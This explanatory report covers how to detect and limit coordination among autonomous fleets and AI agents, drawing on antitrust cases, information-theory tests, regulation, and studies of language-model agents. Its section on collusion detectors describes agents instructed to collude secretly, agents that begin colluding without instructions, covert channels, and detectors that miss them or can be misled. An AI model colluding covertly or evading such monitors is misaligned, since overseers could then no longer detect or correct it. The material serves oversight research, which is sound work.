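| Planned fees or delivery areas | No | Where and how the company intends to compete |

The last three rows most resemble the data in the two court cases. Planned fees would work like the airlines' first ticket dates, and idle vehicles are like the landlords' empty flats. A company that knew its rival had no spare robots could raise its fee with little fear of losing customers. The drone protocol used near Dallas requires none of these fields.

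The first row is harder to deal with because the same data serve both purposes. Companies could declare a larger final block to hide the customer's address. In a suburb with 1,000 homes per square kilometre, a block 50 metres by 50 metres covers two or three homes. A block 500 metres by 500 metres covers about 250, but other drones then have to avoid an area 100 times as large.

Restricting how companies use the data avoids this trade-off. The department based the RealPage terms on the principle that companies should not set prices using competitors' private, commercially sensitive data. Under the same principle, Flytrex's traffic service could use Wing's flight plan to choose a route, but the program that sets Flytrex's fees could not use it to find streets where Wing is busy.

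This principle comes from one settlement, and the Department of Justice states that the right limits depend on the industry and the facts. *Proposed DOJ settlement provides guidance on use of competitive information*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, treats the terms as a sign of the government's priorities, though. The 12-month age limit, for example, would not work for flight plans, which have to be current. It would make more sense for delivery histories, because demand on a Friday evening is likely to be similar from one week to the next.

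Deciding which data is private also takes care. In a 2026 judgment from the same litigation, the Department of Justice treats an asking price as public if a landlord would give it to any genuine prospective renter. By analogy, a delivery fee that an app shows to every customer would be public, while a discount for one restaurant chain would not. A searchable record of all of a company's drone flights contains far more than a person on the ground could collect, even though anyone can watch a single drone fly past.

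Companies could signal each other even through data they need to share. Suppose Flytrex starts delivering in Wing's busiest suburb, and Wing responds by registering dozens of flights over Flytrex's busiest suburb. If Flytrex withdraws and Wing then cancels the flights, the sequence would resemble the one involving American's Atlanta fares. Cancellations alone would prove little, because restaurants run late and customers change their minds. An investigator could compare Wing's cancellation rate with its usual one, check whether customers had placed orders for those flights, and look for internal messages about why Wing filed the plans.

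## A statistical test for coordination in groups of AI agents

In the airline and rent cases, the Department of Justice had internal documents that showed what the companies understood, but an outside observer of a delivery fleet has only a record of what the vehicles did. Researchers have tried to detect coordination in such records with information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another. The most detailed attempt used language-model agents in a guessing game. Nobody appears to have tried this method on a delivery fleet, although the calculations would be the same.

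### How much one robot's route reveals about another's

Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose two robots each avoid Mill Street on half of all days. If they always make the same choice, knowing one robot's choice settles the other's, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If their choices are unrelated, it is 0. The general formula is:

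I(A;B) = sum over all combinations of: p(a,b) × log₂(p(a,b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b)))

Here p(a,b) is the share of days with a given combination of choices, while p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each robot alone. Suppose an observer records these shares:

| | Robot B avoids the street | Robot B uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A avoids the street | 41% | 9% |
| Robot A uses it | 9% | 41% |

Unrelated robots would put 25 per cent in every cell. These figures give 0.32 bits, so the choices are clearly related.

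Snow alone could explain the shares in the table. They would be exactly the same if it snowed on half the days and each robot, deciding alone, avoided the street on 90 per cent of snowy days and 10 per cent of clear ones. Conditional mutual information, written I(A;B|E), measures the dependence that remains after accounting for the shared environment E. The observer calculates the mutual information separately for snowy and clear days, then averages the two values, weighted by how common each kind of day is. Here both values are 0, because once the observer knows whether it snowed, knowing one robot's choice doesn't help predict the other's.

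The result depends on what the investigator includes in E. Robots that share a map of obstacles, for example, coordinate through it. An investigator who included the map in E as part of the environment would remove that coordination from the data and fail to detect it.

### Information that no single robot carries

Synergy is information that several agents' actions carry together and that no one of them carries alone. The standard example is the exclusive-or rule. A and B are independent fair bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and C is 1 only if they differ:

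| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose A and B are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and C is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Knowing A or B alone gives 0 bits of information about C, because C is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing both gives 1 bit, because together they determine C. A fleet would follow this rule if a third robot left the depot only when exactly one of the other two was out. Comparing the robots two at a time would show no connection.

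Partial information decomposition splits what two sources reveal about a third quantity into four parts:

I(A,B;C) = found only in A + found only in B + redundant + synergistic

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) explains that redundant information is present in both sources, so adding the information from each would count it twice. Robots that all react to the same snowfall carry mostly redundant information. In the exclusive-or example, the entire bit of information is synergistic.

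The example also shows how a badly chosen E can cause a false alarm. A and B are unrelated, but when C is 1, each determines the other, so I(A;B|C) is 1 bit. An investigator who controls for something the robots caused, such as a jam on the pavement, can make unrelated robots look coordinated.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot send messages or see each other's guesses, and they do not know how many others there are. After each round, they all learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

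Agents that behave identically usually fail. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 127, and each agent guesses the midpoint of the range it considers possible. They all guess 25, then 12, 18, 15 and 13, and get stuck between 12 and 13, because ten equal whole-number guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. If they choose between 12 and 13, they reach 127 only when seven guess 13 and three guess 12. The agents can communicate only through the feedback, since each guess changes the total and therefore what all ten learn.

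Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. "Plain" agents received the rules and advice to guess the midpoint. "Persona" agents also received an invented identity, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin. "Theory-of-mind" agents received a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and complement them.

For the analysis, Riedl compared each guess with an equal share of the target and recorded it only as high or low. One measure covers the whole group:

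group score = I(group error now; group error next round) − sum over agents of I(agent's guess now; group error next round)

A positive score means that the group's total predicts its own future better than the ten agents' separate contributions do. If all ten agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times, so the score can miss synergy. A second measure calculates how much synergy there is between two agents' current guesses in predicting the pair's next guesses, and takes the median over all pairs. Riedl also measured how much information three agents' guesses together provide about the group's next error, which indicates whether the agents are aligned on the common goal.

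Even unrelated agents can score above 0 in a short game, so Riedl compared the scores with those of shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which destroys any stable roles. Another cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and rearranges them. In the version described in the appendix, the blocks of all ten agents move together, so this shuffle disrupts each agent's own habits over time as well as any delayed response to the others. A higher score than this shuffled data produces is therefore weak evidence that agents respond to one another.

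A "functional" baseline deals with this problem better. It consists of simulated agents that search for the midpoint mechanically, without trying to complement each other. Riedl subtracted their behaviour from that of the real agents and tested what was left.

### What the guessing groups showed

About 3.5 per cent of the 600 groups, or 21, had a group score with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a score that high less than one time in twenty. Chance would be expected to produce 30 such groups. Riedl found evidence of coordination only after pooling the groups, when the typical score was above the shuffled baseline under all three instructions, with p-values between 0.02 and about 10⁻¹⁶. An investigator usually has one fleet rather than 200 copies of it, and would have to pool data from separate weeks or districts instead.

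The pair measure was more sensitive, giving significant results in 37 per cent of plain groups, 44 per cent of persona groups and 18 per cent of theory-of-mind groups. The overall share of groups with significant results fell from about 32 to 20 per cent with a more cautious definition of redundancy and a different correction for small samples.

The choice of baseline mattered even more. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, the pair measure gave these p-values:

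| Baseline | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trends over time removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Mechanical midpoint search removed | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Every condition except theory of mind shows synergy with one baseline, while only theory of mind does with the other. Riedl trusts the functional baseline more because it removes what agents would do by merely following the feedback. That is reasonable, but the baseline's mechanical agents are also much more regular than language models that make no attempt to coordinate. A p-value of 0.025 is also weak support, since it would not be significant after correcting for testing three conditions.

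Better evidence comes from the three-agent measure, which was above its baseline only in the theory-of-mind groups (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁴). Agents in these groups were aligned on the goal, and more of these groups had agents with distinct, lasting habits. But the three kinds of group solved the task about equally often. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better.

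Four other models played the same game, with 100 groups per condition. The share of groups that found the number varied widely:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Most groups of agents running Llama 8B, the smallest model, swung between too high and too low until the game ended. Yet the agents in at least 80 per cent of these groups had significantly different habits, so distinct roles are poor evidence of useful coordination.

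Qwen3's agents failed in another way, by reasoning in endless loops when the feedback seemed contradictory, for example when 8 had been too low and 9 too high. They often did not account for the other agents changing their guesses in the meantime. Riedl reduced the problem by telling the agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered more than once.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses Riedl's study as a model for checking claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts. The checks are useful, but the study covers only one game, which was designed to reward synergy. A delivery district has no hidden number, and its robots can do well by staying out of each other's way.

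### Agents that knew their teammates

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested how much agents need to know about each other before they act as a group. They simulated a social network with ten campaign agents and 40 ordinary users. The campaign agents had 50 time steps to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. In one setting, they knew only this goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they held a private discussion every five steps, and a separate agent combined their proposals into a joint strategy.

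| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Density of links among campaign agents | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Overlap in the posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Agents that knew who their teammates were became as closely linked as agents that planned together, but the overlap in what they re-shared increased less than half as much.

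Each figure averages only three runs, which Orlando and colleagues considered too few for significance tests on the network measures. They report highly significant differences in overlap, but those tests treat every pair of agents as a separate observation. Pairs from the same run share agents and react to the same posts, so there is much less evidence than the number of pairs suggests.

The campaign agents had an overlap of 0.28 before they knew their teammates, compared with 0.11 for ordinary users. Most of the similarity an outsider could detect came with the common instruction. Shared driving software could similarly mislead an observer into thinking that delivery robots are coordinating.

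### What to record, and for how long

To test a delivery fleet, an investigator would need records of the robots' choices and of everything else that might explain them:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Zone, direction and speed of each robot at fixed intervals | The choices to compare |
| Time, weather, road closures and foot traffic | The environment E |
| Orders placed in each zone | Separating demand from coordination |
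| Owner and software version of each robot | Finding similarity caused by shared software |
| Map entries and messages, if available | Possible channels, to keep out of E |

The record has to be long because mutual information comes out too high in small samples. Chance patterns always look like some dependence. *Interaction Networks from Discrete Event Data by Poisson Multivariate Mutual Information Estimation* (2020) points out that estimates from noisy data do not come out at exactly 0 even when they should, so a shuffle test has to set the threshold. A standard approximation for the average excess, in bits, is:

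excess ≈ (options for A − 1) × (options for B − 1) ÷ (1.39 × number of observations)

If each robot has two options, such as using Mill Street or avoiding it, 72 observations reduce the excess to 0.01 bits. If each robot can be in any of ten zones, the same reduction takes about 5,800 observations. Collecting these takes 49 days at one observation every five minutes, ten hours a day. Separating four kinds of conditions, such as wet and dry weather at busy and quiet times, extends this to more than six months. These figures are too low, because a robot that is in a zone at noon is usually still there at five past, so successive observations are not independent.

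Recording fewer options shortens the wait for enough data, which is one reason Riedl reduced guesses to high and low. But coarse records can hide coordination. If two robots divide a zone street by street, their movements look unrelated when the record includes only which zone they were in.

### Testing 4,950 pairs

A fleet of 100 vehicles contains 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs. If no vehicle responds to any other, testing each pair with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will still flag about 248 pairs, which could be mistaken for a network of coordinating vehicles.

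The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. Each pair then needs a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 4,950, or about 0.00001. A shuffle test can reach this only with about 99,000 shuffles per pair, whereas Riedl's main analysis used 200. It takes less computation to shuffle the whole fleet's data at once, record the highest score of any pair, and repeat this many times. The investigator then flags only the pairs whose scores in the original data exceed 95 per cent of those recorded scores.

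Repeating the test every evening raises the overall chance of a false alarm. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that works like betting. The investigator starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each observation by a factor that averages no more than 1 if there is no coordination. In that case, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the investigator checks it.

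Suppose two unrelated robots would make the same choice half the time. The investigator could multiply the score by 1.26 whenever they match and by 0.74 whenever they don't. If the robots actually match 63 per cent of the time, the score reaches 20 after about 90 independent observations on average. To allow for testing all 4,950 pairs, the investigator can wait until the score reaches 99,000, which takes about 340 observations on average. The correction makes the study roughly four times as long, which is manageable.

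None of these corrections accounts for an unmeasured common cause. At lunchtime, all 4,950 pairs may be truly dependent because every robot heads for the restaurants. Shuffling data across the whole day would remove this rhythm and make the real fleet look coordinated by comparison. A better shuffle swaps a robot's data from one Tuesday noon with its data from another, which keeps the daily and weekly rhythm but breaks any link between robots on a particular day.

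The test will still count the effects of one-day events, such as a burst water main or a football match, as coordination if E omits them. Human couriers from an unrelated company offer a partial check. If their routes are as closely linked as the robots', something in the district is probably the cause. But the couriers do not run the robots' software, so this comparison cannot reveal a fault the robots share. To rule out such a fault, the investigator needs to force one robot to deviate, as economists did with pricing programs.

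### Finding out who responds to whom

Mutual information has no direction. Transfer entropy adds one by measuring how much A's past reveals about B's next move beyond what B's own past reveals:

transfer entropy from A to B = I(A's past; B's next move | B's past)

Transfer entropy can point from one robot to another even when the first has no influence on the second. Suppose two robots travel along Mill Street five minutes apart and each turns back at a trench. The first robot's turn predicts the second's, so transfer entropy points from the first to the second, although the second would have turned anyway.

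Chains cause a similar error. If A influences B and B influences C, A may also appear to influence C directly. *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015) shows with small networks of oscillators that such indirect links often make transfer entropy misleading. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) addresses this by also accounting for the other members of the network. An investigator cannot account for all 98 other robots at once, because even with two options each, they have more combinations than any record could cover. Practical methods therefore build up a short list of likely influences on each member.

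Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing*, developed such a method for brain recordings, with tests that limit false alarms across the whole network. With longer recordings, the method found more true links for a given number of false ones.

Movement tracks can also reveal the distance over which agents influence each other. *An information-theoretic approach to infer the underlying interaction domain among elements* (2020) recovered this distance from tracks alone, using simulated particles from a modified version of Vicsek's flocking model. The estimate became less clear as noise increased and as tracks got shorter. For road traffic, *Causality Graph of Vehicular Traffic Flow* (2020) infers a network of influences from Californian traffic data without a road map, but it uses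 total flows, not individual vehicles.

Other researchers study how individual road users influence each other. The method in *Curb Your Attention* (2024) learns which ones do so in order to predict their movements better. Its training penalises too many links, because the program may otherwise link everyone to everyone. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) uses a model of a driver's preferences to estimate whether the driver would still have made a manoeuvre if another had acted differently, so the estimate is only as good as the model. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) notes that studies of vehicle tracks have become good at identifying which vehicles interact and how strongly, but seldom examine how that dependence changes during an encounter.

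Most links that these methods find on a road come from ordinary driving, such as one car yielding or braking for another. An investigator of a delivery fleet would learn more from links between robots several streets apart. If the robots cannot sense each other and no common cause explains the link, information must be travelling by some other channel.

An investigator with access to the driving software could measure directly how much each vehicle's actions depend on the others, instead of inferring it from their tracks. In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three simulated agents to push a box and calculated how much each agent's action would change if another agent's state changed slightly. The most influential agent was not always the same one, and could change as the task moved from pushing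 straight to turning.

### How well detectors find collusion

Several 2026 benchmarks test detectors on AI agents known to have colluded. The usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a colluding case gets a higher suspicion score than an honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Rose and colleagues trained detectors on the internal activations of language models, the numbers a model computes while it writes, using simulated committees in which some agents had secret instructions to collude. The best detector for each of four models scored 0.99 or higher on a different task, in which agents secretly counted cards at blackjack. No single way of combining the agents' scores was best in every case. This fits the theory, because the best test depends on how many agents collude, and a group of 100 has about 10³⁰ possible subgroups. The detectors worked less well on agents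 that had begun to collude without instructions.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that such high scores are misleading. When they added agents that were told to collude but refused, a detector like Rose and colleagues' could not tell the refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). A detector trained with refusers among its honest examples scored 1.00, but it had mostly learned to recognise the instruction to collude, and its score fell to 0.61 once the researchers removed that instruction from the text the model was processing.

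They also found that the timing of the test matters. After the committee had voted, a rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option scored 0.990, but before the vote there was nothing for it to flag. An investigator testing a fleet could make the same mistake by choosing districts because prices there had risen and then counting the rise as evidence of collusion.

Public behaviour revealed little in these committees. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued openly for the group's option before the vote. A detector given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5 per cent of attempts when set to allow false alarms in 1 per cent of honest cases. Vehicles may reveal more, because avoiding a street changes where a robot can be seen.

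Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, judged agents by their actions as well as their messages. For each agent they calculated regret, the gap between its actual reward and the best it could have had given what the others did. Two agents had an advantage if their average regret was lower than that of the other agents. When the researchers gave the two a private channel without telling them to collude, their advantage grew in 11 of 19 models, but their messages looked clearly more collusive in only two. If the channel had no effect, chance would produce growth in nine or ten models, so 11 is weak evidence of an effect. When the researchers told the two to maximise their joint reward, the advantage grew in 15 models. The method requires the auditor to know which agents might be working together.

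Detectors that rely on behaviour alone would suit rival companies better. *CABAL* (2026) tests some of these detectors on simulated reviewers who collude when bidding for papers. The detectors use only the bids and authorship, and their results are compared with those from the same simulation with honest reviewers. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a detector for agents from different companies. It combines mutual information, shuffled identities and timing, but Ghanem has so far published only placeholder results.

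For a fleet, the false-alarm rate matters more than AUROC because collusion is probably rare. Mohsin and Rahman's best detector of agents' own decisions caught 45 per cent of attempts at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Suppose a fleet test did equally well and one day in 1,000 involved collusion. Over 100,000 days of records from many fleets, the test would flag 45 of the 100 collusive days and about 999 innocent ones. About 96 per cent of the alarms would be false, so an investigator would need an intervention test or the companies' records before accusing anyone.

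## Auditing and limiting a fleet whose messages cannot be read

An auditor may be unable to get a company's records or experiment on its fleet. Companies encrypt their messages, delete them after a few weeks and treat many of them as trade secrets. The auditor can still learn something from the remaining evidence, and a city can limit what a fleet does without reading its messages.

### Four levels of access

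With full message logs, an auditor can reconstruct which robot had which information, and when. Suppose robot 3 reports a scooter on Mill Street at 12:00:05, and robot 7 receives the report a second later and changes its route at 12:00:07. The timing suggests that the report caused the detour, but robot 7 might have been about to turn anyway. If the company has kept that day's software and sensor recordings, the auditor can replay the trip without the report. If robot 7 continues up Mill Street in the replay, the report caused the detour.

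Auditors can rely on a company's logs only if the company is honest. In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Even an auditor who can read every message cannot rule out hidden signals in them.

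Traffic records list who contacted whom, when, and how much data they sent, but not the contents of the messages. Suppose the servers of two rival robot companies exchange a short message every five minutes, and an auditor notes ten occasions when one company's robots left Mill Street. If the departures were unrelated to the messages, each would have a one-in-five chance of coming within a minute after one. The chance of at least five of the ten doing so would be about 3 per cent, and the chance of all ten doing so about one in ten million. Ten out of ten would be strong evidence of a connection. But the records would look the same whether the messages were warnings about a blocked pavement or an agreement to divide up the streets.

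Auditors can also learn from which machines contact each other. Robots that contact only their company's server may be following a dispatcher or reading a shared map, while robots that contact each other may be dividing up tasks. If complete records show no contact between two companies, the companies did not exchange messages directly, but a food platform could still have passed information between them.

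An auditor who has data only on vehicle movements can test whether one fleet's choices depend on another's, though such tests produce false alarms. Drones may become easier to track, since the FAA has proposed that delivery drones broadcast Remote ID, a radio signal that gives a drone's identity and position. With a few receivers around Wylie, an observer might find that Flytrex's drones take off late whenever a Wing drone is about to cross their path. That would suggest that Flytrex responds to Wing's flights, but it would not show whether Flytrex learns of them from the shared register or from its own receivers.

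Public complaints are the weakest evidence, and regulators have had to rely on them. The California State Assembly's paper notes that the DMV knew about stalled robotaxis only from social media and the news. It also cites a 2023 letter in which San Francisco's transportation authority warned that emergency calls probably captured only a fraction of the stops, because few people are out late at night to see them and many would not think to call.

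Two independent sets of complaints can give a rough idea of how many incidents went unreported. Suppose residents report 30 cases of robots blocking a pavement in a month, couriers report 20, and 10 cases are on both lists. Residents noticed half of the couriers' cases, so if they noticed half of all cases, the total is:

30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60

The estimate is too low if both groups mostly notice robots on the same busy streets. An accurate count also doesn't explain why the robots stopped.

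Complaints can, however, lead to better records. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* lets the department send a company a formal notice based on a credible report from the public or on a public website. The department can then request records of every incident of the same type, with times, coordinates and software versions. The regulations apply to motor vehicles on public roads, so they cover driverless vans but apparently not robots that stay on the pavement.

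### A hundred cars and 276 cameras near Nashville

One experiment shows how much equipment it takes to measure a fleet's effect from outside. Over one working week in November 2022, researchers drove 100 automated cars in the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The cars were meant to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which drivers brake and accelerate in turn for no visible reason. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) called it the largest traffic experiment with automated vehicles on an open highway up to that time.

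*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) describes the camera system, which has 276 cameras on 40 poles along 4.2 miles of the road, or roughly one pole every 170 metres. A delivery district one kilometre square, with a street every 100 metres, has about 22 kilometres of street and would need about 900 cameras at the same density. Fewer cameras might be enough for slow sidewalk robots, although trees and parked vans would hide some of the robots.

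The cameras recorded every vehicle on the road, so researchers could measure how the automated cars affected other drivers. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that one automated car, by driving differently in one of the four lanes, reduced the swings in speed over time and the differences in speed among vehicles.

This result is for a single car, and the effect of all 100 is harder to separate from ordinary variation. Every morning has its own accidents, weather and number of commuters, and nobody can repeat the same morning without the test cars. Researchers can only compare test days with ordinary ones. The smallest change that would stand out is roughly:

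2 × day-to-day variation × √(1 ÷ test days + 1 ÷ ordinary days)

The 2026 study used about 45 weekday mornings over nine weeks in 2024 and found complex stop-and-go waves on all of them. If the amount of hard braking typically varies by 20 per cent from one morning to another, comparing 45 ordinary mornings with five test mornings would reveal the fleet's effect only if it changed braking by about 19 per cent. With 20 test mornings, a change of 11 per cent would be enough. The ordinary mornings should also come from the same season as the test, and the 2024 mornings did not.

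Unlike an outside auditor, the Nashville researchers also knew which cars were automated, when the automation was on and what it was supposed to do.

### Cutting a link and comparing

An earlier experiment on a ring road gave a clearer result with far less equipment, because the researchers could switch the automation on and off. People drove a line of cars round a circle, and after about 90 seconds a steady stop-and-go wave formed. The researchers turned on automatic speed control in one car, and the wave soon disappeared. When they turned it off, the wave came back. *Control of multi-agent systems* reports that the automation cut fuel use by 43 per cent and heavy braking by 98 per cent.

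The wave's return is the most convincing evidence, because a wave might fade by chance while the automation is on but is unlikely to reappear by chance just after the researchers turn the automation off.

An auditor could test a message link in a delivery fleet by switching it off in one district on randomly chosen days, although no company appears to have published such a trial. The auditor would then compare how often the robots there changed route before reaching a blocked street, with and without reports from other robots. Links that carry collision warnings would stay on throughout.

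It is better to keep the robots connected and send them a map with no new entries than to disconnect them. Disconnecting them could give a false result, because a robot programmed to stop when it loses its connection will stop whether or not it was using the other robots' reports. The trial should switch the whole district because, if only one robot is cut off, the others stop receiving its reports and no longer provide a clean comparison.

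A smaller effect takes more trips to detect. Suppose robots that receive the reports turn off early on 80 per cent of trips and robots without them on 50 per cent. About 36 trips of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If the figures were 55 and 50 per cent, it would take nearly 1,600 of each. A real trial needs more, because trips on the same day share weather and orders.

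If the robots behave the same way with and without the reports, the auditor learns only that this link made no difference under those conditions. The robots may have used another channel, or the streets may have been clear that week.

### Limits on what a channel can carry

A regulator or a company can also restrict the messages themselves. The information a channel can carry has an upper limit:

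information per hour ≤ free bits per message × messages per hour

The free bits are the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages a sender could choose from. If a robot can report one of 1,024 stretches of pavement and one of eight types of obstacle, it has 8,192 possible messages, which is 13 bits. A fixed format reduces the free bits, and a rate limit reduces the number of messages:

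| Message | Free bits | Messages per hour | Most bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, 200 characters from a set of 64 | 1,200 | 60 | 72,000 |
| Obstacle report in a fixed format | 13 | 60 | 780 |
| The same report, at most every ten minutes | 13 | 6 | 78 |
| "Blocked" or "clear", for a place the server names | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The count must include every choice the sender has, including when to send, not just the wording. A robot that must report at fixed times, whether or not it has news, has fewer choices than one that can report at any time.

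These limits prevent fleets from exchanging detailed plans or price lists, but not from making simple agreements. Naming one street out of 1,024 takes only 10 bits. Two companies that already have an understanding about Mill Street can confirm it each day with one bit. Tight limits also block useful data. At 780 bits an hour, a one-megabyte photograph of an obstacle would take about 14 months to send.

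Delays are more selective, because some data stay useful longer than others. Figures on a rival's waiting orders help a company that sets its fees by the hour, but they are much less useful to it a month later, when a city planner can still use them. Drones that avoid each other in flight can't use data that old, because in the Budapest simulations even a one-second delay required more space between them.

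### Limits on where vehicles go

A cap on vehicles per street limits the harm even when nobody knows why they gather. With a cap of two, eight Waymos could not have been stuck in the Atlanta cul-de-sac. Some system has to keep count, though. The company's server could issue two permits for the street and let a robot enter only if it holds one. A robot that broke down there would keep its permit, so the cap would still hold.

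Caps can also move a problem elsewhere, since robots without a permit might wait at the corner and block that instead. If two companies shared the permits, one could hold both all day to keep its rival out, so a city would need a separate cap for each company or a time limit on each permit.

The last limit concerns what vehicles do when they lose their connection. A network failure can affect a whole fleet at once, so a response that is safe for one vehicle may be bad for a hundred. Vehicles that stopped on the spot caused trouble on Wuhan's elevated roads, though a lost connection may not have been why they stopped. Sending every robot back to the depot could be just as bad, because they would all arrive together. It would be better for each robot to move out of the roadway or the middle of the pavement, wait, and return after a random delay.

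### Which rules cover fleets

American and Chinese rules contain some of these limits, but most of their reporting requirements concern individual vehicles:

| Rule | Single vehicles | Fleets |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed US Part 108, for drone operators | Records of each flight, reports of lost links | Stricter approval for larger fleets |
| Proposed US Part 146, for drone data services | Checks that drones follow their plans | Separation of different operators' drones |
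| US federal crash reporting | Each crash | None |
| California's 2026 rules | Crashes, stoppages, system failures | Cuts in fleet size, orders to leave an area, a note of simultaneous stoppages |
| China's draft standard | Driving when the link fails | None |

The FAA had not issued the final Part 108 rule when AVweb reported on it on 3 December 2026, four days before the deadline. The requirements described here therefore come from the August 2025 proposal, and the final version may differ.

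According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the proposal would require operators to record each flight's time, path, altitude and destination, and to report lost communications and data service failures to the agency. Operators would also need FAA approval for each area, with an estimate of daily flights, and a plan for lost connections. Fleet size matters mainly for the type of approval. A small, lower-risk operation would need a permit, while a larger one would need a certificate, a safety management system and a training programme.

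The companion rule, Part 146, would regulate "automated data service providers", the official name for traffic services like those near Dallas. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that these providers would need FAA certification and would belong to the same legal category as flight schools. This part of the proposal comes closest to overseeing several fleets together. A comment from a North Dakota drone test site, reported in AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026), predicts that crewed aircraft will eventually use the same services, giving those services a broader view of air traffic.

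Two features would limit its value to an auditor. First, a drone company could act as its own data service, as Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* points out, so an auditor might depend on records kept by the company under investigation. Second, the fact sheet says data services must keep test data, compliance data and software revisions, but doesn't list the messages they exchange. If the final rule also leaves out messages, auditors could have less to examine than under the current scheme near Dallas, which calls for all data to be kept for 45 days. When the FAA reopened the proposal for comments in early 2026, its priorities were right of way and the detection of crewed aircraft rather than either of these issues, according to Ray (2026) in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*.

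Companies must report crashes of driverless vehicles on American roads to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They reported 927 in the 12 months before the California State Assembly's June 2026 paper. These figures cover only crashes, so they would not include a hundred cars that stopped together without hitting anything.

California's April 2026 rules require companies to file quarterly reports on "immobilizations" and to state in each report whether several vehicles from the same manufacturer stopped at the same time. This appears to be the only one of these reporting rules that directly covers group behaviour.

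However, a stop counts under this definition only if the vehicle was in a traffic lane and someone had to retrieve it or drive it, either on site or remotely. Most of Waymo's long stops in the San Francisco blackout ended with the car driving on by itself, so only the roughly 63 cases where people moved the car would clearly have counted. A regulator with only these reports would have missed most of the jam. The question about simultaneous stops also covers only one manufacturer, so it would not reveal two companies' vehicles blocking each other.

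California's powers to restrict fleets are stronger than its reporting requirements. In August 2023, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and junctions, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the company's permit. It instead negotiated a voluntary 50 per cent cut in the fleet. It can now order such a cut across all or part of a service area. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also mentions limits on how fast, where and in what weather vehicles may drive.

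Local emergency officials can now close an area to driverless vehicles by sending their operator an electronic message. The operator has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay away, although the vehicles may take longer to get out. This is useful in a fire or a blackout, but it adds another way for one false or mistaken message to move a whole fleet.

The DMV used its new powers in November 2026. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the agency barred all of Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three had entered the same construction closure on US Route 101, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. The three cars may each have misread the closure, or the second and third may have followed the first. The DMV could act without knowing which, because every car in the fleet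 could make the same mistake.

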